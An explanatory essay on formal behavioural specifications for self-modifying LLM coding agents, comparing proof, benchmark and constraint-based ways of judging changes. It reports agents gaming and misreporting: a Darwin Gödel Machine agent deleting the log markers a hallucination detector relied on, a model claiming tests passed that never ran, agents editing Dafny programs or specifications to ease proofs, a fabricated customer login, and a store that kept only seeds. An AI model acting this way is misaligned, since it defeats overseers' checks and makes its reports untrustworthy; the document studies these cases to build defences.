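# Formal behavioural specifications for self-modifying LLM code agents

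## Agents that rewrite their own code, and how changes to them have been judged

A self-modifying code agent is a program that calls a large language model (LLM) to write and run software, and that can also change its own code, prompts, tools, or the weights of the models it calls. Researchers build such agents because a good change raises a score, such as the share of software bugs the agent fixes. A formal behavioural specification is a precise, machine-checkable statement of what a program must do. With one, designers set some requirements in advance and hold every later version of the agent to them, while the rest of the agent stays open to change.

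An LLM on its own takes in text and returns text. To make it act, engineers wrap it in ordinary code called a harness, which assembles the prompt, reads the answer, runs any tool the answer calls for and puts the result into the next prompt. In *Agentic Large Language Models*, Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) write this as agentic LLM = LLM + harness. In a code agent, the tools read, edit and run files. Given a software repository and a bug report, the agent can open the relevant files, change a few lines, run the tests, look at what failed and try again, without human direction between steps.

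### Three things that can change

An agent that edits software can edit its own harness, because the harness is also software. In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) let an agent rewrite its tools, prompts and workflow in this way, but kept the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) frozen.

An agent can also write new programs that call models. In *SEVerA* (Banerjee, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a "planner" LLM writes a program for a given task, such as handling airline customers' requests, and that program calls other models while it runs. Such a program deserves separate treatment from the harness that wrote it, because users run the program directly and the harness may not have changed at all. The weights of the models that the program calls can change too. Once the program is written, SEVerA trains those models to raise the program's score further.

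Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, divide the field by whether the model's weights or the "scaffold", their word for the harness, is changed. They note that scaffold changes are typically faster and easier to undo. The two kinds of change also affect guarantees differently. Editing a program's text voids any proof about the old text, but the edit is visible. Retraining a model changes what the program does without changing its text. Banerjee and colleagues therefore require guarantees that hold after every such update.

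### A specification for one small function

Suppose an agent writes this Python function, which should return the largest number in a list:

```python
def largest(xs):
    best = 0
    for x in xs:
        if x > best:
            best = x
    return best
```

A specification for it has two parts. The precondition states what must be true of the input: `xs` is a list of whole numbers with at least one element. The postcondition states what must then be true of the output: the result occurs in `xs`, and no element of `xs` exceeds it. Banerjee and colleagues write the precondition as Φ and the postcondition as Ψ, and require of a program f that

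for every input x: Φ(x) ⇒ Ψ(x, f(x)).

For the empty list Φ is false, so the specification asks nothing of the function there.

A test checks a single input. For [3, 8, 5], the function correctly returns the largest number, 8, and it will pass every test that uses only positive numbers. For [−4, −2], it returns 0, which is not in the list. If the visible tests, which the agent can run while it works, use only positive numbers, they won't reveal the bug. A held-out test, which the developers keep from the agent and use only to judge the result, would catch the bug if it happened to include a list of negative numbers.

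A verifier is a program that tries to prove the formula above for all lists at once, and it rejects the code if it finds no proof. It can't find one here because the claim is false. If the second line were `best = xs[0]`, a proof would exist, because after each step of the loop `best` would be the largest element seen so far, and so at the end it would be the largest of all. A verifier may also reject correct code if it fails to find a proof that exists.

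### Proof as the standard: the Gödel machine

*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) proposed a theoretical machine that must prove a change to itself is worth making. One part of its starting program deals with the environment, even if only clumsily, and the other searches for proofs. The program also carries axioms that describe the starting program itself, what its designers know about the environment, what counts as reward, and how each hardware instruction changes the machine's memory. Under one sample axiom, the total reward rises by 3 whenever two particular input bits are both 1.

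The searcher builds pairs, each consisting of a candidate rewrite and a proof. It can extend a proof only through a few fixed instructions that append an axiom or apply a rule of inference, so no false step can get in. It keeps going until some proof ends in what Schmidhuber calls the target theorem: carrying out this rewrite now yields higher utility than leaving the program as it is. Utility here is the expected sum of rewards r from the present moment t to the end of the machine's life T, given the state s of the machine and its environment Env:

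u(s, Env) = E[r(t) + r(t+1) + … + r(T) | s, Env].

Then the machine executes the rewrite, which may replace anything, the proof searcher included.

This standard is demanding because the theorem has to show that switching now is better than leaving the program to keep searching, which might find a better rewrite later. Schmidhuber therefore argues that each change the machine makes is globally optimal, relative to its axioms, its resources and its initial way of searching for proofs.

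The machine must pass over every improvement it cannot prove. Some improvements have no proof, since any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic contains true statements that it cannot derive, and others have proofs too long to find in the time available. For LLM agents the difficulty is more basic. Zhang and colleagues note that even an apparently useful change, such as adding a testing tool, may help in one setup but confuse the agent in another, depending on how the model was trained. Proving that the tool raises expected reward would require axioms that predict how the model will respond to it, and nobody has such axioms.

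The theorem guarantees that the new version will collect more reward, but not that it will leave a certain file alone or never issue a refund against policy, unless somebody has written those requirements into the utility function.

### Benchmarks as the standard: the Darwin Gödel Machine

Zhang and colleagues kept the self-rewriting and dropped the proof. Their Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) judges each new version by running it on coding problems. It maintains an archive of agents and repeats the following loop:

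1. The archive starts with a single agent, which consists of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and two tools. One tool runs shell commands, and the other views and overwrites files.
2. The system draws a parent from the archive at random, favouring agents with high scores and few children. Every archived agent keeps some chance of selection.
3. The parent goes through the logs of its own benchmark attempts and proposes one feature to add.
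4. The parent then receives that proposal as a coding task, in which the repository to edit is its own source code. The edited copy is the child.
5. The system runs the child on 10 benchmark tasks, on 50 more if it can still edit code, and on a further 140 if it ranks among the best so far. (These are the numbers for SWE-bench.) A child that compiles and can still edit code enters the archive. The system discards the rest.

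So a child with a low score stays in the archive but is unlikely to become a parent. Zhang and colleagues wanted this because a mediocre agent may carry a feature that becomes useful several generations later, and the ancestry of their best SWE-bench agent includes two drops in score. The rule for choosing parents stayed fixed throughout, and the agents could not change it or the archive. The DGM did not test statistically whether a child really beat its parent, which would be a middle course between a proof and a raw score.

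After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50.0% of the problems on a subset of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real issues from open-source Python projects. The starting agent had solved 20.0%. On Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The changes behind these gains were sensible and fairly mundane: viewing a file by line range, replacing a single string instead of overwriting the whole file, and making several attempts and having a model pick the best one. The changes also helped when Zhang and colleagues swapped in a different model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with which the starting agent scored 19.0% and the evolved one 59.5%.

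By the end of 2026, those absolute scores are out of date. The approach has lasted better, including its central assumption that an agent that scores higher on coding problems will also be better at improving itself.

### What the successors changed

The Self-Improving Coding Agent (SICA), a close relative of the DGM, appeared in the same year. According to *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026), SICA uses its best version so far to edit the code. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026) reports that SICA's score rose from 17% to 53% on a random subset of SWE-bench Verified.

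Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026), in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, tested the central assumption that an agent's own score predicts the best result among its descendants. On 60 SWE-bench Verified tasks, they found only weak correlations, 0.29 for the DGM's measure and 0.44 for SICA's. Their Huxley-Gödel Machine (HGM) instead pools the results of an agent and all its descendants, which gave a correlation of 0.78. Starting from the same initial agent, which scored 40%, HGM reached 56.7% on those tasks, the DGM 53.3% and SICA 50.0%. HGM solved only two more tasks than the DGM, so the clearer gain is in computing time, which fell by more than half.

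*Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) keeps HGM's method of choosing parents but gives the agent better evidence for each edit. The agent sees its attempts at several tasks side by side, or its own failure next to another lineage's attempt at the same task. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that better evidence does not guarantee a correct edit.

*Live-SWE-agent* (Xia, Wang and colleagues, 2025) does without the DGM's long evolutionary run, which costs about $22,000 on SWE-bench. While it works on a bug, the agent writes small scripts, such as a search tool or a viewer for an odd file format, and uses them straight away. The loop around the model does not change, and no separate step accepts or rejects a new tool. This worked well with strong models but badly with a weak one. On 50 problems, GPT-5-Nano's score fell from 44% to 14% because it kept getting stuck in loops.

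The newest work, *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (Ren, Rong and colleagues, 2026), removes benchmark scores from the self-improvement loop. Its system, ELITE, has the current agent build seven modified versions of itself. An LLM then inspects the code of all seven and combines the compatible parts into one successor. The program only has to pass a fixed set of checks: it must compile, import, keep its required interfaces and get through a short trial of its main functions.

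| System | What decides which changes carry on | Tasks and model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DGM | Benchmark score, through the choice of parent | SWE-bench Verified subset, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| HGM | Pooled scores of an agent and its descendants | All of SWE-bench Verified, GPT-5 mini | 53.2% | 61.4% |
| Mendel Gödel Machine | As in HGM | 60 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 68.3% | 78.3% |
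| Live-SWE-agent | No separate decision | All of SWE-bench Verified, Gemini 3 Pro | 74.2% | 77.4% |
| ELITE | Fixed validity checks and an LLM's reading of the code | 60 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 60.0% | 85.6% |

The rows can't be used to rank the systems, because they use different models and tasks. (For Live-SWE-agent, "before" is the plain agent on which Xia and colleagues built it.) Ren and colleagues, however, compared ELITE directly with the DGM and HGM. On the SWE-bench Pro tasks, the DGM reached 86.7% and HGM 88.3%, slightly ahead of ELITE, but both had used those same tasks to guide their evolution. On SWE-bench Verified, which none of the three had used, ELITE scored 73.3%, the DGM 63.3% and HGM 65.3%. The two older systems appear to have overfitted to the tasks they evolved on.

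ELITE also shows how much pass-or-fail checks can contribute. When Ren and colleagues switched them off, the average score across three benchmarks dropped from 76.1% to 52.0%, below the 62.7% the agent scored before any self-modification. The checks stop a broken version from becoming the ancestor of all later versions. They don't measure coding skill, and some versions that passed them scored worse than their parents.

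### The agent that removed the markers

In a side experiment, Zhang and colleagues gave the DGM a different goal. With a very long prompt, Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes wrote out a tool call and an invented result as ordinary text instead of calling the tool. In one case it reported that six tests had passed when none had run.

To measure this, the researchers had the agent's code add markers to the log whenever a tool really ran. A detector then searched the model's own text for those markers, which would mean that the model was imitating a tool call. On each task, an agent earned up to 1 point for a log free of such imitations and, once it had achieved that, up to 1 more for using tools in every call to the model. The final score, out of 2.0, was the average over three SWE-bench tasks. The agents could not see the detector's code and had instructions not to change the markers.

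In a run of 150 rounds, Agent 96 scored 1.67 by honest means. Its lineage had improved the logging of tool calls and then tried various remedies, such as deleting a claimed tool result from the text when no tool had run. Agent 114 reached the perfect 2.0 after only two modifications. It had removed the markers that the detector looked for, so the detector found no hallucinations even though the problem remained unsolved. Read in isolation, the edit could pass for routine tidying. It replaces three marked log entries with a single record of the tool's name, input and result, under a comment about using a "structured format instead of text markers".

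Zhang and colleagues saw this kind of cheating more often when the agents could read the checking code, so hiding the detector had helped somewhat. But the detector relied on markers in a file that the agent could edit, and the instruction to leave them alone appeared only in a prompt, with nothing in the system to enforce it. Agent 114 was the best version in the archive by the only standard the DGM applied, so the rule for choosing parents would favour it. Neither a higher score nor a Gödel machine's proof that the score would rise could have exposed the problem, since the score did rise. What can designers require of every version of such an agent, whatever its score?

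## Separating what must always hold from what should improve

Agent 114 would have failed a simple requirement that the log contain a marker whenever a tool runs. The DGM had no mechanism for such a requirement, because after a basic check that a child agent still worked, it judged the child only by its score.

Banerjee and colleagues keep requirements and scores apart. They treat the choice of a program f as a constrained optimisation problem:

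maximise (1/|D|) · Σ R(x, y, f(x)), summed over the examples (x, y) in D,

subject to: for every input x, Φ(x) ⇒ Ψ(x, f(x)).

The training set D is a fixed list of inputs x, each with a reference answer y where one exists, and |D| is the number of examples. The reward R is a score for the output f(x), usually from 0 to 1. The soft objective is to maximise the average reward. The precondition Φ and the postcondition Ψ together form the hard constraint. A program that violates this constraint on even one valid input is ruled out, however high its average reward. The candidates for f include every program the planner can write in the permitted language, with every possible setting of the weights of the models that program calls.

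The average reward is calculated over the inputs listed in D, but the hard constraint must hold for every valid input. In one SEVerA task, the agent receives a program in Dafny, a language with a built-in verifier, and must add annotations that help the verifier finish its proof. Some agents cheat by changing the program itself, for instance the starting value of a variable, until the proof becomes easy. The hard constraint therefore requires the output to parse and to match the input apart from annotations, and the score is the share of programs that then verify. On one benchmark, D holds 50 of 760 programs. A high average reward is evidence about those 50, but the constraint applies to any program that parses, including programs nobody has written yet.

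### Why a penalty is not a constraint

It would be simpler to keep a single score and subtract points for violations. Suppose agent A succeeds on 95% of requests and violates a rule on 1%, while agent B succeeds on 90% and never violates it. With a penalty weight λ, the score is

success rate − λ × violation rate,

which gives A 0.95 − 0.01λ and B 0.90. A wins whenever λ is below 5.

A designer who notices this might raise λ to 10, and B would win. But a self-modifying system keeps producing new candidates. If agent C succeeds on 96% of requests and violates the rule on 0.1%, it scores 0.95 at that weight and beats B, as it would at any weight below 60. Whatever the weight, a candidate that violates the rule can still outscore B if its gain in success exceeds the penalty. A hard constraint excludes both A and C.

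The penalty also depends on D. Suppose A breaks the rule only when a customer paid with a voucher, and no example in D involves a voucher. A's measured violation rate is then zero, so the penalty is zero whatever its weight.

Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, show that sometimes no penalty weight gives the right answer, even when the violations are visible. Suppose we want to minimise cos x for x between 0 and π/2, while keeping sin x at or below some limit ε between 0 and 1. The best permitted x is the one where sin x equals ε. Replacing the limit with a penalty of weight c means minimising cos x + c·sin x instead. That curve bulges upwards, so its lowest point is always at one end. If c is below 1, the answer is π/2, which breaks the limit. If c is above 1, the answer is 0, which uses none of the allowance.

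They saw something similar when they trained a classifier whose average predicted probability for one class had to be at least 70%. They tried 20 fixed weights spanning six orders of magnitude, and none landed within a percentage point of the target. A method that raises the weight while the constraint is violated and lowers it when there is slack hit the target with 15 of 20 settings. They concede that a finer search might have found a fixed weight that works. They also argue that penalty weights weaken accountability, because lowering one can pass for routine tuning, whereas changing "no violations" to "at most 1%" visibly changes the requirement.

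A large enough penalty can do better than this suggests. In *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025) train chat models with a penalty that applies only when average harm exceeds a threshold. They prove that if the penalty's weight is at least R_max/ε, where R_max is the largest possible reward, the best solution exceeds the threshold by at most ε. For rewards from 0 to 1 and an ε of 0.001, the guarantee requires a weight of at least 1,000. But they acknowledge that the guarantee covers only average harm, and in practice they use a moderate weight instead of the one in the theorem.

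A constraint on average harm can hold even when some responses are unsafe. In *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024) give the example of two responses with harm scores of −10 and 5, where any score above zero is unsafe. The average is −2.5, so the constraint holds despite the second response. In one experiment, they started from a model that met such a constraint although nearly half of its responses were unsafe, and further training with that constraint did not make it safer. Their method stops safe responses from offsetting unsafe ones, but it still uses only prompts in D.

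### An observed rate, a statistical bound or a proof

Once a requirement is a hard constraint, someone has to establish that the agent meets it. The evidence comes in three grades.

The easiest evidence to obtain is an observed rate. If B handles 500 test requests without a violation, its observed violation rate on those requests is zero, assuming only that the count is correct. Applying that result to future requests requires the further assumption that they will resemble the past ones. Counting violations of each rule separately also helps because, as *AI-GRACE* (2026) warns, an overall accuracy score can obscure a small set of unacceptable errors.

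A statistical bound makes the assumption about future requests explicit. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, set part of their data aside, train a chat model on the rest, and then measure the harm cost of its responses to the m prompts they held back. From the mean cost z and the standard deviation s, they compute an upper bound on the true average,

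z + t · s/√m,

where t depends on m and on a failure probability δ that the user picks. If the bound is at or below zero, the algorithm returns the model. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found". Suppose the mean is −0.10, the standard deviation is 1 and δ is 5%. With 100 prompts the bound is about +0.07, so the algorithm returns nothing. With 400 prompts it is about −0.02, and the same model passes. The chance of returning a model whose true average cost is above zero is at most δ, provided that the prompts are independent draws from the distribution the model will face and that the sample is large enough for the formula to hold. As before, the guarantee covers an average and leaves room for individual bad responses.

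The assumption of independence is often false. Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, ran 18,000 missions in which one agent handed its work to another. When both agents were copies of the same model, both failed on 90% of the missions where either did. If each copy failed on 10% of missions, multiplying the two rates would predict joint failure on 1%, but with this overlap it would be about 9.5%. A second copy of the model is therefore a poor safety check on the first. The distribution can also shift, sometimes deliberately. According to *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026), an attacker who can see when a system earns its certificate can imitate clean behaviour until then and switch afterwards.

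A proof covers all inputs, including rare and hostile ones, so it needs no assumption about which will occur. It does depend on a sound verifier, a specification that captures what its writers meant, and the designers' stated assumptions about components outside the proof. SEVerA, for example, assumes that its library functions meet their contracts and always terminate, and that the translation from Dafny into Python preserves the program's meaning. The main drawback is the work of writing the specification and putting the program into a form that the verifier can handle. *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* (2026) includes one intermediate option, bounded model checking, which yields a proof within a fixed bound, such as a maximum number of steps.

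A proof is not always the best evidence. A sound verifier accepts nothing that violates its specification, though it may reject most candidates. But *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (2026) points out that a proof of a narrow specification is not stronger than a statistical claim about a broad one. For example, a proof that a patch changes only permitted files does not show whether the patch creates a security hole. Calling a requirement "hard" also does not determine what grade of evidence supports it. In the contracts of Bhardwaj and colleagues, a single violation of a hard constraint is a breach, yet an agent can satisfy the contract if whole sessions stay free of breaches with probability at least p.

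### Sorting the requirements of a coding agent

Designers can sort a list of requirements by asking the following about each one:

1. **Must it hold on every valid input?** If more success elsewhere could make up for a failure, the requirement is a preference and belongs in the score. Ramirez and colleagues recommend penalties for exactly these cases. "Prefer short patches" is a good example.
2. **Can a program check it?** Given an input and an output, code must be able to answer yes or no reliably. If it can't, it may still be able to check some part of the requirement. That part becomes the hard constraint, and the rest needs testing and human review.
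3. **Is there always some permitted output?** If even one valid input has no permitted output, no program can meet the specification. The designer then has to narrow the precondition or permit a safe way out. In *Agentic Behavior Engineering* (2026), for instance, a contract's acceptable outcomes can include abstaining and handing the case to someone else.

Consider an agent that receives a software repository and a bug report and returns a patch. Its safe fallback is to return an empty patch with a note that it found no fix. The requirements apply to every version of the agent, however it has rewritten itself.

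| Requirement | Every input? | Can a program check it? | Always a permitted output? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change no test files | Yes | Yes, by comparing files | Yes, the empty patch | Hard constraint |
| Leave the repository able to compile | Yes | Yes, with the compiler | Only if it compiled before | Hard constraint with a precondition |
| Keep passing the tests that passed before | Yes | Yes, if the tests give the same result every time | Yes, the empty patch | Hard constraint |
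| Spend at most $5 on model calls | Yes | Yes, with a counter outside the agent | Yes, stopping early | Hard constraint, enforced during the run |
| Create no security hole | Yes | Only in part | Yes, the empty patch | Split |
| Fix the reported bug | No | In part, with held-out tests | Not one the agent can always find | Soft objective |

The rule about existing tests sometimes blocks a correct fix, because the fix would break a test that expects the faulty behaviour. The agent must then return the empty patch and flag the conflict for a person. A designer who finds this too restrictive should change the rule openly.

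Stating the budget in the prompt is not enough, because the model may ignore it. *Agent Contracts* (2026) contrasts such prompts with an external monitor that adds up spending after each action and halts the agent at the limit. Because of this delay, the last call can exceed the limit, so the monitor should stop the agent while the remaining budget still covers the most expensive possible call.

Security is hard to formalise because it matters on every input, but no program can decide for an arbitrary patch whether it creates a security hole. Code can check narrower things, such as whether the patch adds a software package from outside an approved list or calls a function that runs arbitrary text as code, and these checks become hard constraints. For everything else, the best available evidence is expert review of a sample of patches, which supports a statistical bound at most. The narrow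 checks should be named for what they test, because if the project lists them as "no security holes", people will rely on a guarantee that doesn't exist.

Fixing the bug goes into the score because a constraint that required it would exclude every agent anyone can build. Allowing the agent to return an empty patch instead would make the constraint trivial to satisfy, since the agent could do so every time.

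### What the constraints cost

An agent that always returns the empty patch meets every hard constraint in the table but fixes nothing. The objection that hard constraints allow safe but useless agents is therefore correct. Banerjee and colleagues note that many programs that satisfy a specification earn very little reward, which is why the average reward stays in the problem. An assessor can be safe but useless in the same way, by withholding every certificate and so never certifying a bad system. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* therefore compares assessors only after fixing a minimum rate at which they must certify unattacked systems.

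Constraints can lower the best achievable score, because they only remove programs from the set of candidates, but the loss may be small. Suppose a program can check the rule that agent A breaks on 1% of requests, and a designer wraps A in code that replaces each forbidden answer with a refusal. At worst, all of those forbidden answers had counted as successes, and A's success rate falls from 95% to 94%. The wrapped agent never violates the rule and still scores four points higher than B.

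Banerjee and colleagues prove that wrapping a model never lowers its average reward if three conditions hold. The reward must rank every permitted output above every forbidden one for the same input, code must be able to check the postcondition on any given output, and there must be a fallback, a simple, proved piece of code that always returns something permitted. The wrapped model's average reward is strictly higher if the bare model broke the rule anywhere in D. A could lose one point only because its score rewarded some forbidden answers.

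This reasoning treats each request as one question with one answer. In a longer interaction, blocking an action affects what follows, and that effect has to be measured. In *The Verifier Tax*, Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026) ran two small open models on 2,970 simulated airline and retail customer service conversations. In some versions, the same model, in a second role, reviewed each proposed action and could block it. With the company's rules in its prompt, this reviewer caught up to 94% of forbidden proposals. Yet the agents still completed fewer than 5% of tasks both correctly and within the rules, and they used 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens.

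The agents rarely followed the rules even without the reviewer, so that result is not strong evidence that constraints ruin performance. Unreviewed agents completed at most 2.6% of tasks within the rules, and adding the reviewer changed the overall success rate by less than four percentage points. Blocking the agents rarely led them to find a compliant way to complete the task. In one case, a customer hesitated to share personal details, so the agent logged in with an invented "John Doe" and the postcode 12345, and the benchmark gave it full marks. The reviewer was also not a hard constraint, because it was a language model and the system let the last proposal through after three rejections in a row. Sah and colleagues suggest replacing it with ordinary code that rejects any customer or order number that has not already appeared in the session.

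Evaluations also need to measure how often the fallback is needed and whether a search with a limited budget finds a good program among the permitted ones. On the second question, Banerjee and colleagues report higher scores with constraints than without them. The evidence on both sides of this argument is thin. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviews 38 studies and gives seven of the field's nine main empirical claims its lowest certainty rating. It also notes that the evidence for the "verifier tax" comes from a single study.

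## Writing a specification that says what was meant

"Change no test files" is a hard constraint, but a verifier can't prove anything about an English sentence, so someone has to turn it into a precondition Φ and a postcondition Ψ. In SEVerA, Banerjee and colleagues build both conditions for four quite different tasks by joining small checkers with logical operators such as "and" and "for every". Each checker is a program that the user supplies and trusts, and it answers yes or no.

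### Four rules and their formulas

In the Dafny task, the rule in words is "add annotations, but leave the program alone". The input x is a program without annotations, and the output y is the agent's annotated version. If strip(y) means y with its annotations removed, the rule becomes:

Φ(x): x parses.

Ψ(x, y): y parses, and strip(y) has the same syntax tree as x.

A syntax tree is the structure that a parser extracts from a program's text. Moving a line break doesn't change the tree, but changing a single number does. SEVerA calls this check noDiff.

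The check comes from *DafnyPro* (Banerjee, Bouissou and Zetzsche, 2026), which gives an example of the cheating it prevents. One program swaps small array elements towards the front, and its loop starts from `b := a+1`. The model changed this to `b := a` and added the invariant a ≤ b ≤ n, a claim that must hold before every pass of the loop. At the start of the altered loop, the invariant requires only a ≤ n, which is easier to prove than the a+1 ≤ n required with the original line. But the altered loop also examines an element that the original skips, so the proof is about a different program.

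Such edits were possible because the model wrote out the whole program again on each attempt. The alternative, inserting annotations separately, is awkward when loops are nested or scattered. Earlier checkers compared the versions in ad hoc ways and missed some changes. DafnyPro uses Dafny's own parser to remove the annotations, and rejects any attempt in which the rest of the program differs from the original. With this check in place and two further aids for finding proofs, Claude 3.5 Sonnet succeeded on 86% of the programs in the DafnyBench benchmark, 16 percentage points more than without the two aids.

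Even this rule depends on what counts as an annotation. A Dafny program contains preconditions and postconditions, and DafnyPro treats them as part of the program. If it counted them as annotations, an agent could weaken a postcondition until the proof succeeded. Dafny also has an `assume` statement, which the verifier accepts without proof, so an agent allowed to add `assume false` can prove anything.

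The second task is to answer a maths question with a symbolic expression, and the rule is that the expression must be well formed. A grammar can define "well formed" exactly. For instance, an expression might be a number, a variable, or two expressions joined by +, −, × or ÷ inside brackets. Ψ(x, y) then holds if these rules can produce y. For the question "Ana had n apples and ate 3; how many are left?", (n − 3) passes and "n minus three" fails. The wrong answer (n + 3) also passes, so it loses reward but doesn't violate the constraint.

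For an agent that calls tools, a typical rule is "verify the customer's identity before opening a booking". The output here is a sequence of calls c₁, …, cₖ, and Ψ becomes:

for every i, if cᵢ opens a customer's booking, then some earlier call cⱼ verified that customer's identity.

Banerjee and colleagues take the checker for such rules from Agent-C, a system with its own language for policies about the order and content of tool calls. The checker reads the proposed call along with the calls made so far, so the agent can run it before making each call.

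In the last task, the agent fits a formula to noisy measurements, and the formula must be consistent with what scientists already know. Suppose g(t) is the fraction of a drug left in the blood after t hours. Then Ψ might require that 0 ≤ g(t) ≤ 1 for every t ≥ 0. A curve that follows the data closely but dips below zero after the last measurement is invalid. This check is harder than the others because evaluating g at a thousand values of t doesn't show that the bounds hold at any other value. It requires a proof, or a solver that can handle every t at once.

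### Rules that relate one version to the next

A designer can impose any of these rules on each version of a self-modifying agent separately, without looking at its ancestors. Other rules need both the old version and the new one. Let P(v) be the set of files, tools and network addresses that version v can use. "Permissions never grow" then becomes

P(new) ⊆ P(old).

If every change satisfies this rule, then even after fifty changes the agent can use nothing that the original could not. A rule with a tolerance, however, allows small losses to accumulate. Under "at most 1% slower than the previous version", the agent can be 64% slower than the original after fifty changes, since 1.01⁵⁰ ≈ 1.64, so such a rule should compare each version with a fixed reference version.

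The permissions rule can also be too strict, because once a version drops a permission, none of its successors can get it back. A designer who doesn't want that can replace P(old) with a fixed list that only a person may extend. In either case, P(v) has to include everything the version can reach in practice. A version that may run shell commands can open any file the shell can open, even if its official list includes only two files.

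Since noDiff compares two programs, designers could also apply it to the agent's own source code, for example to require the function that counts spending to stay the same between versions.

A proof about a program can be rechecked each time the program changes. *Maybe we've been thinking about verification backwards* (Lorica, 2026) describes this process for lean-zip, a compression library written in Lean, a programming language with a built-in proof checker. Its developers proved that decompressing a compressed file always gives back the original, for any data and any compression setting. AI agents then repeatedly rewrote the code to make it faster. Lean rechecked the proof after every change, and a change that broke the proof could not be accepted until the proof worked again. In one benchmark, lean-zip compressed 212 MB of files in 4.57 seconds, against 5.77 seconds for a Rust implementation,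 though some other libraries were faster still and lean-zip used more memory.

The benchmarks were needed as well as the proof, because a pair of functions that return their input unchanged would also recover the original every time without compressing anything.

### How a valid proof can miss the point

*Reality Is the Final Verifier* (Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar loophole, found by an agent that had to speed up a key-value store, a database that saves a value under a key and returns it on request. The new version handled about six times as many requests per second and passed every correctness test. But the benchmark generated its values from a seed, and the agent's program stored only the seed and recomputed each value when a request came in. The fault went beyond a lack of durability, the guarantee that data survive a crash, because the program did not keep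 the values that clients supplied even while it was running.

Krentsel and colleagues take the case from *The Time Is Here for Just-in-Time Systems* (2026), an earlier paper by several of the same people, and they admit that it had not occurred to them to write down that a store must store things. That was a missing requirement. In formal terms, they could have demanded that

for every key k and value v, if a client saves v under k and nobody overwrites it, reading k returns v.

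This formula is still not enough if the verifier's model of the environment is wrong. Suppose that model lets clients send only values from the benchmark's generator. The agent's program then satisfies the formula under that model, and a valid proof will confirm it. The developers have to correct both the requirement and the model of what clients may send.

Krentsel and colleagues argue that nobody can certify either problem as solved for an open, changing system, because people discover what they want by using a program, and any description of the world leaves something out. They allow exceptions for small, closed problems. For example, requiring an 8-bit adder to output (x + y) mod 256 is a complete specification, as long as nobody cares about its speed or power consumption.

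A specification can also be true only because its premise is never true. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) give an example where a model had to translate the deliberately wrong step "3ˣ = 5, so 3ˣ⁺² = 51" into Lean (the correct value is 9 × 5 = 45). The model declared x to be a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, so the premise is never true and the wrong step has a valid proof. Similarly, if Φ is false for every input, every program meets the specification.

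False assumptions about the software underneath a program are harder to spot because the specification often doesn't state them. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* reports the results of running a fuzzer, a tool that tests a program on many generated inputs, on a verified implementation of the zlib compression format. The fuzzer found a buffer overflow in the Lean runtime, the code that supports every running Lean program. The proof about the zlib code could still be correct, but it assumed that the runtime worked correctly.

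### Testing the specification first

Developers can test a specification much as they test a program, by trying it on cases where they know the right answer. It should accept programs that are known to be good and reject programs that someone has deliberately made wrong. Take the function that should return the largest number in a non-empty list `xs`:

| Program | Does the result always occur in `xs`? | Is it always at least as large as every element? | Should the specification accept it? |
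|---|---|---|---|
| `max(xs)` | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| `xs[0]` | Yes | No | No |
| `sum(abs(x) for x in xs)` | No | Yes | No |
| The faulty version that starts from 0 | No | Yes | No |

Without the clause that the result must occur in the list, the last two programs would pass. The good program catches the opposite mistake of requiring too much. If the writer required the result to be larger than every other element, `max` would fail on [8, 8]. Supplying one concrete input that satisfies Φ also helps, because it rules out unsatisfiable conditions such as 3ˣ = 5 with x a natural number.

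*Specula* (Cheng, Su and colleagues, 2026) automates a version of this for large systems such as databases. Its agents write a model of the system's possible states and steps, along with invariants that every reachable state must satisfy. Specula then records real runs of the code and checks that the model can reproduce them. It also searches the model's states for any that break an invariant. An agent could pass the first check with a model so loose that it permits everything, but that model would also permit invalid states, which the second check would find. Across 48 open-source systems, Specula found 249 bugs and reproduced all of them in the real code.

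One of those systems, MongoDB, shows why a textbook rule may be the wrong one. The standard version of the protocol it follows requires a committed entry to be on durable storage on a majority of servers. MongoDB offers a faster but less safe setting that counts an entry as committed once most servers have it in memory. Specula found in the project's revision history that this choice was deliberate, and wrote a weaker invariant to match. Recovering rules from code and its history has a limit, though. If this method had been applied to the agent's key-value store, it might have recorded the store's failure to keep any values as a design decision.

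Another safeguard is to have two people formalise the same rule independently, then look for a case where their formulas disagree. For "change no test files", one person might protect everything in the tests folder, while the other also protects the configuration file that determines which tests run. A patch that edits only the configuration file would satisfy the first formula and violate the second, so somebody has to decide which was meant. Agreement is weaker evidence than disagreement, because both people may have forgotten the same thing. Krentsel and colleagues raise this problem about automated reviewers that all work from the same incomplete requirements. Two copies of one language model would be a particularly poor choice, because Bhardwaj and colleagues found that such copies often fail together.

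### What people should review

None of these checks can establish what the users want, so people have to review the specification at some point, which isn't easy. In *Are we formal proofs yet?* (2026), the engineer Arnaud Spiwack describes writing specifications for a small program that solves logic puzzles, while an agent wrote the code and the proofs. The main invariant was about 50 lines long, and Spiwack's first attempt left parts out. The agent sometimes changed the specification, or assumed a statement it was supposed to prove. Once, it duplicated the entire program to avoid proving that a rewritten version was correct.

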